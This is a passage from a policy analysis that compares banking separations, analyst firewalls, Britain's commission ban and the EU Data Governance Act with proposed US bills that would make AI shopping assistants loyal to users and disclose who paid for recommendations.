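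A legislature would not face the same legal obstacles. Both judges had to fit the remedy to a past offence, whereas a statute can forbid a combination of businesses before anyone has broken the law. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a 2021 American bill, would have barred certain large platforms from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025) notes that such a rule may be easier to administer, as Khan argued, but is more likely to forbid harmless or useful conduct.

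ChatGPT's advert system is new and still separate from the answering model, so a law of this kind should be much easier to carry out now than after years of shared engineering. But the system depends on users' conversations, so selling the advert business would mean either sending private conversations to another company or leaving the buyer with a much less valuable product.

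## Banks: separation by law, and firewalls around analysts

Congress passed laws separating banks from other businesses in 1933 and 1956, and Britain passed a milder one in 2013. These laws protect deposits and the financial system at least as much as they protect people who take a bank's advice, so they are better evidence of how separations survive than of whether separation makes an adviser loyal. The closer precedents for advice are the firewalls that American regulators built around stock analysts in 2003 and Britain's ban on commission for investment advisers.

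### Deposits and securities: the Glass-Steagall Act

A commercial bank takes deposits and lends the money out. An investment bank helps companies raise money by underwriting, which means buying their new shares or bonds and reselling them to investors. In the 1920s American banks could do both. Citibank led the way in marketing the securities it underwrote to its ordinary banking customers, according to GlobalCapital's *Old Money*. The quality of what it sold fell sharply during the boom, and buyers lost heavily in the crash of 1929.

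The underwriting fee was one temptation. *Banks in Capital Markets* (Drucker and Puri, 2006) describes another, which arises when a bank has already lent to the company whose securities it sells. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a headphone manufacturer and learns from the accounts that the company is failing. It can underwrite $10 million of bonds for the company, sell them to savers on the strength of its own reputation, and have its loan repaid from the proceeds. The bank has then earned a fee and passed the risk of default to the savers.

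The Glass-Steagall Act, part of the Banking Act of 1933, required deposit-taking and most securities business to be under separate ownership. Banks had a year to choose between them. J.P. Morgan kept its deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Congress feared, among other things, that losses on securities would bring down banks, and the Banking Act also created federal deposit insurance.

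The Glass–Steagall Act separated commercial and investment banking less completely than its reputation suggests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Glass–Steagall Act* points out that banks could still underwrite government bonds, and that the Act left banks, regulators and courts to work out the status of many other activities. The weakest part concerned affiliates, which are companies under the same parent. A bank could not have an affiliate "engaged principally" in the forbidden kinds of underwriting and dealing. In 1987 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decided that an affiliate was not "engaged principally" in them if they brought in no more than 5% of its revenue. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996.

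A company can earn more under a percentage limit by enlarging the total. An affiliate that earned $400 million from government bonds could earn about $21 million from corporate securities under the 5% limit, and about $133 million under the 25% limit. Moving another $400 million of government bond business into the affiliate doubled both figures. These exemptions were the main way regulators weakened the Act before its repeal, according to *Bank vs Dealer Capital*, a study of American dealers. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, and in 1999 Congress repealed the ban on affiliates.

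The separation lasted 66 years in law but only a little over fifty in practice. A law separating AI assistants from shops or advertising networks would need to define a small amount of the other business that companies could still do, and the regulator setting that limit would hear mostly from companies that wanted it higher.

### Whether the conflict hurt investors

Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act in response to scandal and a plausible theory that banks were unloading bad loans on the public through their securities affiliates. Sixty years later, Kroszner and Rajan (1994) tested that theory in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* by matching securities that the affiliates had underwritten before the Act with similar ones from independent investment houses. The affiliates' securities defaulted less often, the opposite of what the theory implied. Kroszner and Rajan found no evidence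 that banks had fooled the public, which seems to have allowed for a possible conflict of interest when it decided what to pay.

A second paper, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1995; final version 1997), is closer to the choice between firewalls and separate companies. In the 1920s some banks underwrote through an internal department, while others set up an affiliate with its own capital and board. Kroszner and Rajan found that the departments handled companies and securities that looked higher in quality, yet got lower prices for them. Buyers apparently paid less for a bond when the people selling it were too close to the people who had made the loan. Banks moved strongly towards affiliates during the decade, and regulation doesn't seem to explain the shift. Some managers worried about how the in-house arrangement looked to buyers.

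That is a good argument for legal separation, but it weakens the case for requiring it, since Kroszner and Rajan concluded that the market might push banks into a structure that would satisfy regulators anyway. Most later research also found that the harm was small. Drucker and Puri reviewed studies of the prices investors paid and of how the securities performed afterwards, and found little support for the view that banks exploited the conflict. Many studies found that a bank's involvement was a sign of quality, because the bank knew the company from lending to it.

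The evidence from the 1990s is less comforting. Focarelli, Marques-Ibanez and Pozzolo, in *Are universal banks better underwriters?*, examined about 4,000 corporate bonds from the last years of Glass-Steagall and found that those underwritten by banks' affiliates were more likely to default than those underwritten by investment banks. The affiliates were new to the business and may have accepted weaker clients to win market share. That would be bad underwriting rather than deception of customers, but the buyers still lost money.

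Little of this reassurance probably carries over to assistants, because it depends on how bond markets work. Everyone who buys the same bond on the same day pays much the same price, so professionals who suspect the seller push the price down even for the saver who suspects nothing. Nobody does this for a person who asks an assistant about headphones. If sceptical users ignore a slanted recommendation, the trusting user still gets the wrong pair at full price. Buyers in the 1920s could also tell whether they were dealing with a bank's internal department or a separate affiliate, whereas an assistant's users can't see how closely the people who build it work with the advertising staff.

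### Banking and commerce: the 1956 Act

The Bank Holding Company Act is closer in form to a rule that would separate AI assistants from shops. A holding company is one that owns others. By the 1950s some holding companies owned chains of banks along with factories, property and insurers, and critics feared that such a bank would lend cheaply to its sister companies and turn down their competitors. A bank that owned a headphone business, for example, could read a rival manufacturer's business plan and then refuse the rival a loan. Khan counts banking among the precedents for separating platforms from commerce.

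The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 made companies that controlled two or more banks give up most businesses unrelated to banking. Companies that owned a single bank were exempt, and many large banks reorganised to qualify until Congress ended the exemption in 1970. By then the law defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans, so a company could buy a bank, drop one of the two activities, and own what lawyers called a "nonbank bank". Congress stopped new ones in 1987 but let existing ones continue, as the Cato Institute notes. Certain state-chartered "industrial banks", most of them in Utah, kept an exemption. Walmart applied to open one in 2005 and withdrew in 2007 after heavy opposition.

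The 1999 law let banks combine with securities firms and insurers but kept the general bar on combining banks with commerce. That bar is the most durable of the bank separations, though it has been patched repeatedly.

A similar law for assistants would be hard to write because it would have to define "assistant". ChatGPT is plainly an assistant, but Rufus is part of Amazon's shop. If the law covered Rufus, Amazon would have to remove a help feature from its own website. If it didn't, any maker with something to sell could offer a "shopping helper" beside its general assistant and send users there, much as companies bought banks and gave up one kind of loan to avoid the legal definition of a bank.

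The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, told Congress in 1995 that dealings between banks and their affiliates had caused material losses to the public insurance funds when banking groups were under severe stress, though such dealings alone had not caused any bank to fail. If an assistant's maker lost money on its shop, its users' savings would be safe and taxpayers would owe nothing. The case for forbidding in advance that one company run both therefore has to rest on the risk to the assistant's advice alone.

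### The British ring-fence

Britain chose legal separation after the 2008 financial crisis, when it had to rescue banks that combined high-street branches with trading on world markets. Parliament passed the law in 2013, and it took effect in January 2019. A large banking group must put its ordinary deposits and payment services into a separate subsidiary, the ring-fenced bank, which may not do most kinds of trading. The group can still own both the ring-fenced bank and the trading business, but the ring-fenced bank needs its own capital and a board with enough independent directors, and it must deal with the rest of the group as it would with an unrelated company.

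The government raised the threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits in early 2025. The regime now covers Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK, according to Linklaters' *HM Treasury set out plans to ease ring-fencing rules for banks*.

The banks have complained about the cost from the start, and the government has been listening. Its review, HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, came out in May 2026 and promised to keep the fence while loosening it in several places. Three of the changes matter here:

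- A "New Growth Allowance" would let ring-fenced banks do more kinds of business, up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets (the total of a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily), according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT consults on ring-fencing reform* (2026). A bank with £100 billion of such assets would get £10 billion of room.
- The Treasury would review the £35 billion threshold every three years, with a view to raising it as deposits grow, as Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT policy paper Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) sets out.
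- The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, proposed in July to remove the rules on sharing operational services across the fence. Its reason, in the summary by PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026), is that other rules on keeping services running and on winding up failed banks have matured.

The Treasury's consultation on the details closed on 8 September 2026, and some of the changes need an act of Parliament. The growth allowance looks much like the Federal Reserve's 5%. It may well be sensible, since a fence that blocks harmless loans to businesses has a cost, but the Fed's figure rose fivefold in nine years.

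The ring-fence is meant to protect depositors and small businesses from what the Treasury calls the "ups and downs of global financial markets", and it has almost nothing to do with advice. A bank can comply fully with the ring-fencing rules and still recommend its own credit card to a customer who would do better with a rival's. The design could still be useful to someone drafting a rule for assistants, especially the requirement for arm's-length dealing. Under such a rule, an assistant company inside Google would have to buy search results and sell advert space on terms it would offer anyone, and its directors would be responsible for the assistant alone.

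### Analysts whose employers wanted the business

An investment bank's analysts study companies and tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. The bank also earns fees from those companies when it underwrites their shares or advises them on a merger, so a "sell" rating can lose it a client. Of all the conflicts of interest in finance, this one most resembles an AI assistant's, because small investors usually get the research free and the bank makes its money from the companies being judged.

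Analysts' independence from bankers broke down badly during the internet boom. One study reviewed in GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) found that buy recommendations at one point outnumbered sell recommendations by 35 to 1. Investigators alleged that bankers had helped to evaluate analysts and set their pay, and had implicitly promised clients favourable coverage. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged shares they were publicly recommending.

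Glass-Steagall would not have stopped any of this, because the 1933 law separated deposit banking from securities business, and research and underwriting were both securities business. Some of the worst offenders had never been deposit banks. A separation works only if it divides the adviser from the particular business that corrupts the advice.

In April 2003 ten firms settled without admitting or denying the charges, and two more settled in 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reported in *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) that the ten paid about $1.4 billion, including $400 million from Salomon Smith Barney, by then part of Citigroup. Two star analysts, Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget, paid $15 million and $4 million and accepted lifetime bans from the industry.

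No firm had to sell its research department. The firms agreed to a thorough functional separation:

- Research and investment banking got separate premises, reporting lines, budgets, and legal and compliance staff.
- Analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions. It had to depend in significant part on how accurate their research was, and the firm had to document its decisions.
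- Bankers had no say in which companies the analysts covered, and analysts could not help to pitch for banking business.
- Firewalls limited conversation between the two sides to permitted subjects, with a chaperone from the legal or compliance staff.
- An independent monitor inspected each firm after eighteen months.
- Each firm published its analysts' ratings and price targets every quarter, so that anyone could check them against what the shares had done.
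- For five years each firm had to offer its customers research bought from at least three independent firms.

OpenAI's separation of adverts from answers covers a smaller part of this list. It separates systems, whereas most of the settlement was about people, especially who sets whose budget and bonus. The last two items would also suit assistants, though nobody has tried them with assistants yet. A maker could publish how often its assistant recommends its own products and its advertisers' products, and a user who asked about headphones could get a second opinion from another company's assistant.

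### What happened to the recommendations

Of the ten studies GAO reviewed, six examined how optimistic analysts' recommendations were, and five of those found that positive recommendations became less common, negative ones became more common, or both. The ratio of buys to sells fell from 35:1 in mid-2000 to 3:1 in June 2003. Much of that fall came before the settlement, while the stock market was collapsing, so the firewalls can't explain all of it. Stronger evidence for their effect is that buy recommendations fell faster at the settling firms than elsewhere after the new rules came in.

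A better test compares analysts with and without a conflict of interest who rate the same share. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that optimistic ratings had become rarer and more informative. According to GAO's account of their work, conflicted analysts were no longer much more likely than others to say "buy", but they were still less likely to say "hold" or "sell".

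Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, reports a more worrying result from a study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. They compared each recommendation with the median of all analysts who covered the share, so an analyst who said "buy" when the median was "hold" scored one step above. They counted a bank as conflicted if it had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger, a wider definition than earlier researchers had used. At the twelve sanctioned banks, the bias fell by as much as 81% after 2003. At other banks, which only had to follow the new industry-wide rules, it stayed strong.

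Those industry rules also separated research from banking, though less strictly in some respects. So the difference came from either the settlement's stricter terms or the punishment, and Larocque leans towards the punishment, which had made biased advice more expensive. Something does seem to have changed inside the sanctioned banks. The bias that remained there came from analysts hired before the settlement, and as they left, unbiased newcomers replaced them. At the other banks, old and new analysts were equally biased. This result is a reason for caution about relying on a written firewall to keep an assistant's maker honest, because much the same rules had very different effects depending on whether a firm had just been caught.

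Wu, Wilson and Wu compared analysts in the United States with analysts abroad. Among those whose employers were advising the company on a merger, optimism fell more in America than abroad, but the results for recommendations made before the deals were mixed.

It is less clear whether the advice became more useful. GAO's studies had mixed results on whether following it made more money, whether investors found it more informative, and whether earnings forecasts had improved. An officer of one investment firm told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

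### Ways around the firewall

The settling firms mostly complied. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, examined them 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found problems in eight of those examinations, mostly trivial ones such as a missing page reference. However, one firm disclosed that its block on electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months. A firewall between an advert system and an answering model could also fail unnoticed, since the assistant would keep replying as usual.

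Bonuses were a bigger gap in the firewall. The settlement forbade firms to pay analysts out of banking revenue, but let them pay analysts out of firm-wide profits, to which banking contributed a great deal. State regulators, academics and institutional investors all told GAO that analysts therefore knew a harsh rating could cost them money. A consumer group argued that only a ban on combining research with investment banking would fix this. Staff who train an AI assistant are in the same position if they own shares in their employer, because they gain when its adverts do well, even if they work apart from the advert team.

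After the settlement most firms went from five grades of recommendation to three, a change that Stulz (2020), in *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*, calls a by-product of the new regulations. With fewer grades, analysts often also showed enthusiasm by marking a few favourites as "top picks". Stulz and three co-authors studied 3,563 of these from 113 firms, and Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* summarises what they found. Top picks were more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank, but on average they were also better investments than ordinary buys. Some were bad, though, and those were more likely to reflect the bank's own aims. Only professional investors could tell which these were. They pay for research and can ring the analyst, whereas small investors just read the free report.

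*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that investors as a whole discounted conflicted advice and were not misled, even at the height of the bubble. GAO cites another study that found biased recommendations had shifted wealth from individuals to institutions. Both can be right, because a share's price reflects the judgement of its most sceptical large buyers, and an amateur who acts on bad advice can still lose money to them.

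### The end of the settlement

The undertakings lasted 22 years. In 2010 a court removed some that industry rules now covered, at the firms' request, but the judge refused to let analysts and bankers talk without a chaperone. In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which applies across the industry. The firms then asked to end the remaining undertakings, and on 5 December 2025 the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) announced the agency's consent. The court approved the change.

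In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, defends the decision. Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms besides the ones that settled. It still requires information barriers, keeps bankers away from analysts' drafts and pay, and bars analysts from soliciting business. It no longer requires a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts, a change that Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to in the Wall Street Journal. Cook points out that regulators never brought a case under the settlement itself, and that when FINRA punished a group of firms for using analysts to win work on one share offering, some were bound by the settlement and some were not.

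Cook is right that it made little sense to keep a special regime for twelve firms permanently. But the 2017 study found that industry rules did little at firms that had not been punished. Its data end in 2009, six years before the stronger Rule 2241, and nobody seems to have tested whether the present rule does better. FINRA's listed plan for research is to "streamline rules" from the last quarter of 2026 onwards.

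### Britain's ban on commission

Britain took the other route for retail investment advice and targeted how advisers were paid. Until the end of 2012, a fund company typically paid the adviser who sold its fund. On a £50,000 investment, an initial commission of 3% would earn the adviser £1,500, with perhaps another £250 for every year the client stayed. A cheap index fund might pay the adviser nothing. The advice looked free, but the client paid for it through the fund's charges.

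From 31 December 2012 the regulator, then the Financial Services Authority, banned these commissions on new advice. Advisers had to agree a charge with the client, who could have it taken out of the investment, but the charge could not vary by fund company. The reform also required advisers to hold higher qualifications and to describe themselves as "independent" if they considered the whole market or "restricted" if they didn't. Commission on life insurance without an investment element remained legal.

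The authority's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in a December 2014 review that sales of products that had paid high commission had fallen, while sales of those that had paid little or none had risen. This is very direct evidence of reduced steering, though it doesn't measure how well clients did afterwards.

**Price.** Fund charges fell by the amount of the old commission, and some fell further. But some clients paid more for the advice itself than before, and few shopped around for an adviser.

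The 2014 review found little sign that advice had become harder to get. A second official review, in March 2016, was less positive. About two thirds of retail investment products were sold without advice in 2014–15, up from about 40% in 2011–12. The share of advice firms that wanted clients with more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The ban was not the only cause. Online investing was growing, the exams had driven some older advisers into retirement, and the big banks were leaving the business after fines for bad advice.

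Still, some people who had been getting biased advice ended up with none, and it isn't obvious that all of them were better off. The same objection applies to a payment ban for assistants, and OpenAI uses it to argue for adverts, but it is weaker for assistants than for financial advisers. An hour of a qualified adviser's time costs well over £100, which is hard to recover from someone with £5,000 to invest, while one more answer from an assistant costs its maker very little. A ban that covered payments for recommendations but allowed labelled adverts would also take away much less of the money that pays for free plans than a ban on both.

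Another limit of the commission ban would matter more for assistants. It still allowed restricted advisers to recommend only their employer's funds. St. James's Place, one of Britain's largest wealth managers, built its business on advisers who sell its own range, and for years it charged many clients an exit fee if they left early. Regulators required such groups to set a realistic charge for advice, so that profits on the funds couldn't quietly subsidize it. But the advisers could still offer only one company's funds, which a ban on outside payments could not change.

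## The Data Governance Act: a neutral intermediary in a separate company

Britain's commission ban changed how investment advisers earned their money but not who owned them. The EU's Data Governance Act regulates both the ownership structure and the conduct of data intermediaries, companies that arrange for people and businesses to share their data. An intermediary must run this service through a separate company, follow rules about what it does with the data, and in some cases act in the best interest of the people the data describe.

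### What a data intermediary does

Suppose a headphone manufacturer wants to know how loudly and for how long people listen to music. Thousands of people have this data on their phones, and some would share it for a small payment. A data intermediation service shows people the manufacturer's request, explains how the manufacturer plans to use the data, obtains their consent and passes the data on. Other intermediaries serve only businesses, for example by running a marketplace where companies offer each other their data.

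The European Union's *Data Governance Act* (2022) defines such a service as one that aims to establish commercial relationships for sharing data between an open-ended number of people or organisations that have data and others that want to use it. The definition excludes services for a closed group of companies, as well as cloud storage, web browsers and email if they only provide technical tools.

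Lawmakers wanted intermediaries to be neutral because they feared conflicts of interest. An intermediary that also sold market analysis could study the data passing through it, or offer better terms to customers of its other products. One that earned more when people shared more would have a reason to encourage them to share too much. The Act's preamble warns against such "misaligned incentives". Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, explained that lawmakers also meant neutral third parties to let start-ups and smaller businesses exchange data without discrimination.

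### The conditions in Article 12

The only structural condition among the fifteen in Article 12 is that an intermediary must provide its service through a separate legal person. The same owner can keep the intermediary alongside all of its other businesses, so this is only legal separation, though the preamble calls it "structural separation". Unlike Britain's ring-fence for banks, the Act doesn't require independent directors, and Article 12 doesn't mention separate staff.

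The other conditions are conduct rules. The strictest one forbids the intermediary to use the data for anything except making them available to the companies that want them. Similarly, the intermediary may use what it learns by watching its customers, such as when and where they used the service and whom they dealt with, only to develop the service, which includes detecting fraud. Together these rules work as a firewall between the intermediary and the rest of its group. They lack the exception for user consent that is the weak point of the Digital Markets Act's rule on combining data.

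The intermediary's prices and other commercial terms may not depend on whether a customer also buys services from it or from a related company. If its parent sells cloud storage, for instance, the intermediary can't give the parent's storage customers a discount on its data-matching service.

Access to the service must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory for both sides, including on price. This neutrality rule covers who can use the service but doesn't determine which manufacturer's request a person should see first.

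Finally, an intermediary that serves individuals must act in their best interest when it helps them exercise their rights over their data. In particular, it must tell them how a company intends to use the data before they consent, and advise them where appropriate. The preamble describes this as a fiduciary duty. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring loyalty, but it covers decisions about data, not other advice such as which headphones to buy.

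Most of the remaining conditions cover practical matters such as security, insolvency and compatibility with other services. One requires the intermediary to keep a log of its activity. Another lets it offer extra tools, such as storage or anonymisation, but only if the customer requests or approves them.

Article 12 does not ban payments to the intermediary. The headphone manufacturer could pay it €1 for every person who agreed to share their data, so the intermediary would gain from each agreement. The preamble warns about misaligned incentives, but no condition specifically addresses them, so people's protection depends on the intermediary's duty to act in their best interest.

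### Why so few companies registered

An intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The authority can later demand information, impose fines, suspend the service, or close it after serious or repeated breaches. An intermediary that asks for a check and passes it may use an official EU label.

The Commission had expected 100 to 150 providers. By November 2025 only 27 had registered, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Supervision also started late. Member states had to name their authorities by 24 September 2023, the day the rules began to apply. Eight months later the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 18 of the 27 states for failing to do so, and six still had not named theirs by November 2025.

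Providers mostly blamed the conditions. At a meeting of the EU's expert board on data, half of respondents said the requirement to set up a separate company was especially burdensome. Providers surveyed for an evaluation of the Act agreed that neutrality and trust were essential, but complained that they couldn't enrich the data or analyse them across sectors. Almost everyone the Commission consulted said it was hard to sustain a business on intermediation without selling such services.

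It is hard to tell how much the conditions mattered, because many potential customers had never heard of these services and some countries had no authority to register with. The count also misses companies that avoided the rules. The French authority told the Commission that the exemption for closed groups had become a loophole.

The cost estimates are also inconclusive. The Commission estimated that setting up a separate company would cost about €2,125, and that overheads for one with 50 employees would be up to €40,000 a year. One medium-sized firm said splitting off its intermediation business would cost more than €1 million. The Commission put an intermediary's fixed costs at about €250,000 a year and calculated that dropping the requirement would cut them by 17%. It assumed that each 10% cut in costs would attract 8% to 14% more providers, and concluded that the change would bring in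 21 to 36 new ones.

That calculation starts from the 150 providers the Commission once hoped for. Applied to the 27 that exist, the same percentages give only four to six new ones. The €40,000 also includes €15,000 for running a payroll, but a company that moved the same 50 people into its parent would still need one for them.

### The proposal to loosen the rules

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital law published in November 2025, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its rules into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, though the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only registered providers could use the EU label.

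The proposal would also replace legal separation with functional separation, so the intermediary would no longer need to be a separate company. Sealmetrics, which sells web analytics software, summarises the new requirement as separate operations, a ban on using the data for the company's other business, and controls on who can access it.

Making the scheme voluntary may matter more than changing the type of separation, because an intermediary that found the neutrality conditions inconvenient could give up the label and keep operating. The European Commission conceded that making the scheme voluntary could reduce oversight and users' trust, but expected the effect to be limited because the market was still small.

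The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). A joint draft from two parliamentary committees in June included new rules on data intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The 2022 conditions apply until the two sides agree on a text.

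### Could the Act already cover an assistant?

An assistant that orders headphones probably isn't a data intermediary. Under the Act's definition, the service must aim to create commercial relationships for the purpose of sharing data. The assistant arranges a sale, and the shop needs the buyer's address only to deliver the goods. Remembering the user's tastes wouldn't bring the assistant under the Act either, because it isn't passing that data to anyone.

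The preamble exempts browsers and email only if the provider learns nothing about the commercial relationships that result. An assistant with its own checkout learns a great deal about them, so it arguably falls outside the exemption. But it would be an intermediary only if it also met the Act's definition. No authority appears to have applied the Act to an AI assistant.

The position would change if an assistant began to trade in its user's data. It might offer the user's listening records to a headphone manufacturer in return for a discount, or manage the user's consents with dozens of companies. The Act expressly covers services between individuals and companies that want their data, so this activity would very likely fall under Article 12. The rest of the assistant would not, because the Act applies only to a company's intermediation activities. The maker could also argue that its partner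 shops are a closed group because they are a fixed circle bound by contract.

### The conditions applied to a shopping assistant

Suppose a new law applied the same conditions to any assistant that holds a user's data and shops for them.

| Condition | What the assistant's maker would have to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal person (structural) | Run the assistant in a different company from its adverts, its shop and its other products | The owner still profits from all of them |
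| No other use of the data (conduct) | Keep conversations and purchase histories away from the advert system and the shop | Steering that doesn't need the user's data |
| Prices independent of other services (conduct) | Charge a shop the same fee whether or not it buys adverts | A fee that rises with the price of the headphones |
| Fair access (conduct) | Let any honest shop connect on the same terms | The assistant never recommends some of those shops |
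| Best interest (conduct) | Explain what a shop will do with the user's details before sending them | The headphones don't suit the user |
| Activity log (conduct) | Record which shops the assistant contacted and what it sent them | The log doesn't explain the choice |

The log is more useful than it looks, because it would show an inspector which shops the assistant never contacted.

The Act's rule on data would need rewriting for AI assistants, because an intermediary only passes data on, while an assistant has to reason about them. Taken literally, the rule would let an assistant pass on what a user had said about cello recordings but not use that information to choose headphones. A workable version would let the assistant use the data only for the user's own tasks. That would still be stricter than OpenAI's firewall, which keeps adverts out of the answers but gives the advert system access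 to the conversation.

Legal separation would also be awkward if the law, like the Act, covered only one activity. The shopping service would have to move into a separate company while the rest of ChatGPT stayed where it was. If a user asked about headphones halfway through a conversation about a train journey, the question would go to a second company, which would have no information about the journey unless the first company shared it. It would be simpler to put the whole assistant in the separate company and leave the adverts and the shop outside.

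Neither version would stop an assistant from steering users toward purchases that earn it a larger commission. If the assistant charged every shop the same percentage of the price, it would meet the conditions on access and pricing but still earn more from pricier headphones. To prevent this, the best-interest duty would have to cover purchases as well as data, or the law would need a payment ban.

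### Costs and funding

Cost, the main objection for small intermediaries, hardly applies to the makers of large assistants. The €1 million that one firm feared would be only about a thousandth of the $1 billion a year that ChatGPT's adverts were bringing in by August 2026. The Commission's reason for accepting weaker oversight, that the market is tiny, also doesn't apply to an assistant with more than a billion users.

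A data intermediary can work with fairly ordinary software, but a separate assistant company would need a model, which it would probably have to get from its parent. Any bias from training would come with the model, and Article 12 doesn't regulate what a supplier puts into the software.

Funding is the greater difficulty. Intermediaries with fixed costs of perhaps €250,000 a year already struggle because of the limits on what they can sell. An assistant costs far more to build and run, and its adverts are valuable because they match the conversation. The Act's rule on data would forbid even the milder targeting that OpenAI first used in much of Europe, which matched adverts only to the topic of the conversation. The assistant company could still sell adverts unrelated to the conversation, but it would earn less and might come to depend on money from the parent it was supposed to be independent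 of. It could also charge users more or cut the free plan.

A law for assistants could soften this by letting the assistant company tell the advert company only the subject of the request, such as "headphones". Advertisers would pay less than for adverts based on the whole conversation, but probably more than for adverts chosen at random. The assistant company would still have some reason to bring up subjects that sell well.

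## Bills and duties written for AI assistants

The Data Governance Act would need extensive rewriting to fit a shopping assistant. In 2026 lawmakers in Washington and Brussels began proposing rules that name AI agents and chatbots, and most of these proposals so far are conduct rules.

### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let people send an AI agent of their choice into large online platforms and would require the agent to be loyal to its user. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published the bill as a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate's record lists no other sponsor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending in the Senate commerce committee.

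The draft calls such an assistant a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform, within limits that the user can revoke. A large platform has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States.

The access rules would settle most of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. A large platform would have to maintain an interface through which outside agents could do whatever the user could do, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. If the platform's own assistant had a special connection to the shop, the platform would have to give rival agents an equivalent one. It could set security standards and charge heavy users a fee in proportion to its costs and risks. If it refused an agent, it would have to report why to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. Perplexity would also have to change, because the bill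 assumes that agents register with the FTC and use the interface. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it doesn't deal with agents that take over a user's browser and act as the user.

A registered agent would have several duties:

- It may not handle purchases or accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, foreseeably harms the user, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
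- It may use the user's data only for the delegated task, and never for advertising, profiling or sale.
- It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must record its actions as it takes them, and show the user the record on request.
- It may pass its authority to another agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent takes on the same duties.

Users could not waive these duties by contract or consent, whereas the Digital Markets Act lets a gatekeeper combine people's data if they agree. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) justifies this strictness by arguing that software with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

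The ban on self-dealing is narrow because it requires both a benefit to the agent and a detriment to the user. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones for $100, and one of them pays the agent's maker $5 a sale. If the agent picks that shop, the maker gains and the user loses nothing, so the clause doesn't seem to forbid the choice. If the paying shop charges $104, the clause does forbid it. The wording is also loose, because the draft defines the agent as software, which has no income. A court would presumably read "agent" to include the provider.

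The rule on data would cause OpenAI more trouble. ChatGPT's advert system reads the conversation, and an agent under this bill could not allow that even if the user agreed. OpenAI could run its purchasing agent as a separate service with its own data and keep the adverts in the ordinary chat. The conduct rule would then lead to functional separation, but only for the part of ChatGPT that buys things. The duties cover agents that act on large platforms, so an assistant that only recommends headphones, or orders them from a small shop's website, appears to fall outside them.

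Senator Warner's bill would not require companies to sell off any part of their business. Goodman (2026), *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of Amazon, which could keep Alexa provided that the assistant acted in the shopper's interests. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, calls the assistants that the bill is meant to prevent "double agents".

The FTC would enforce the duties, could deregister a provider, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. It could also recognise private certifiers, and an agent they approved would be presumed to comply. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could still get all of it from three or four of them.

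### Disclosing who paid

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require disclosure, the weakest remedy, but its requirements are fairly demanding. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the bill in late August. PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 10146, before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The bill covers chatbots and AI search summaries with more than 50,000 monthly users, whoever built the underlying model. A travel site that licenses a model and tells it to favour certain airlines would therefore have to comply, as Wu and colleagues wanted. An operator would have to disclose a commercial arrangement in four situations:

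1. The answer mentions or recommends a product because of the arrangement.
2. The arrangement influences a general answer, including through the order of products or the omission of one.
3. A third party has supplied or funded the hidden instructions, the retrieved documents or the fine-tuning data under such an arrangement.
4. The answer contains a link that earns commission.

These are most of the ways money can influence an answer. The notice must appear with or before the content, be visible without scrolling, and name the kind of relationship. It must stay attached if the user saves or shares the conversation. A voice assistant may not lower its volume when it reads the notice aloud.

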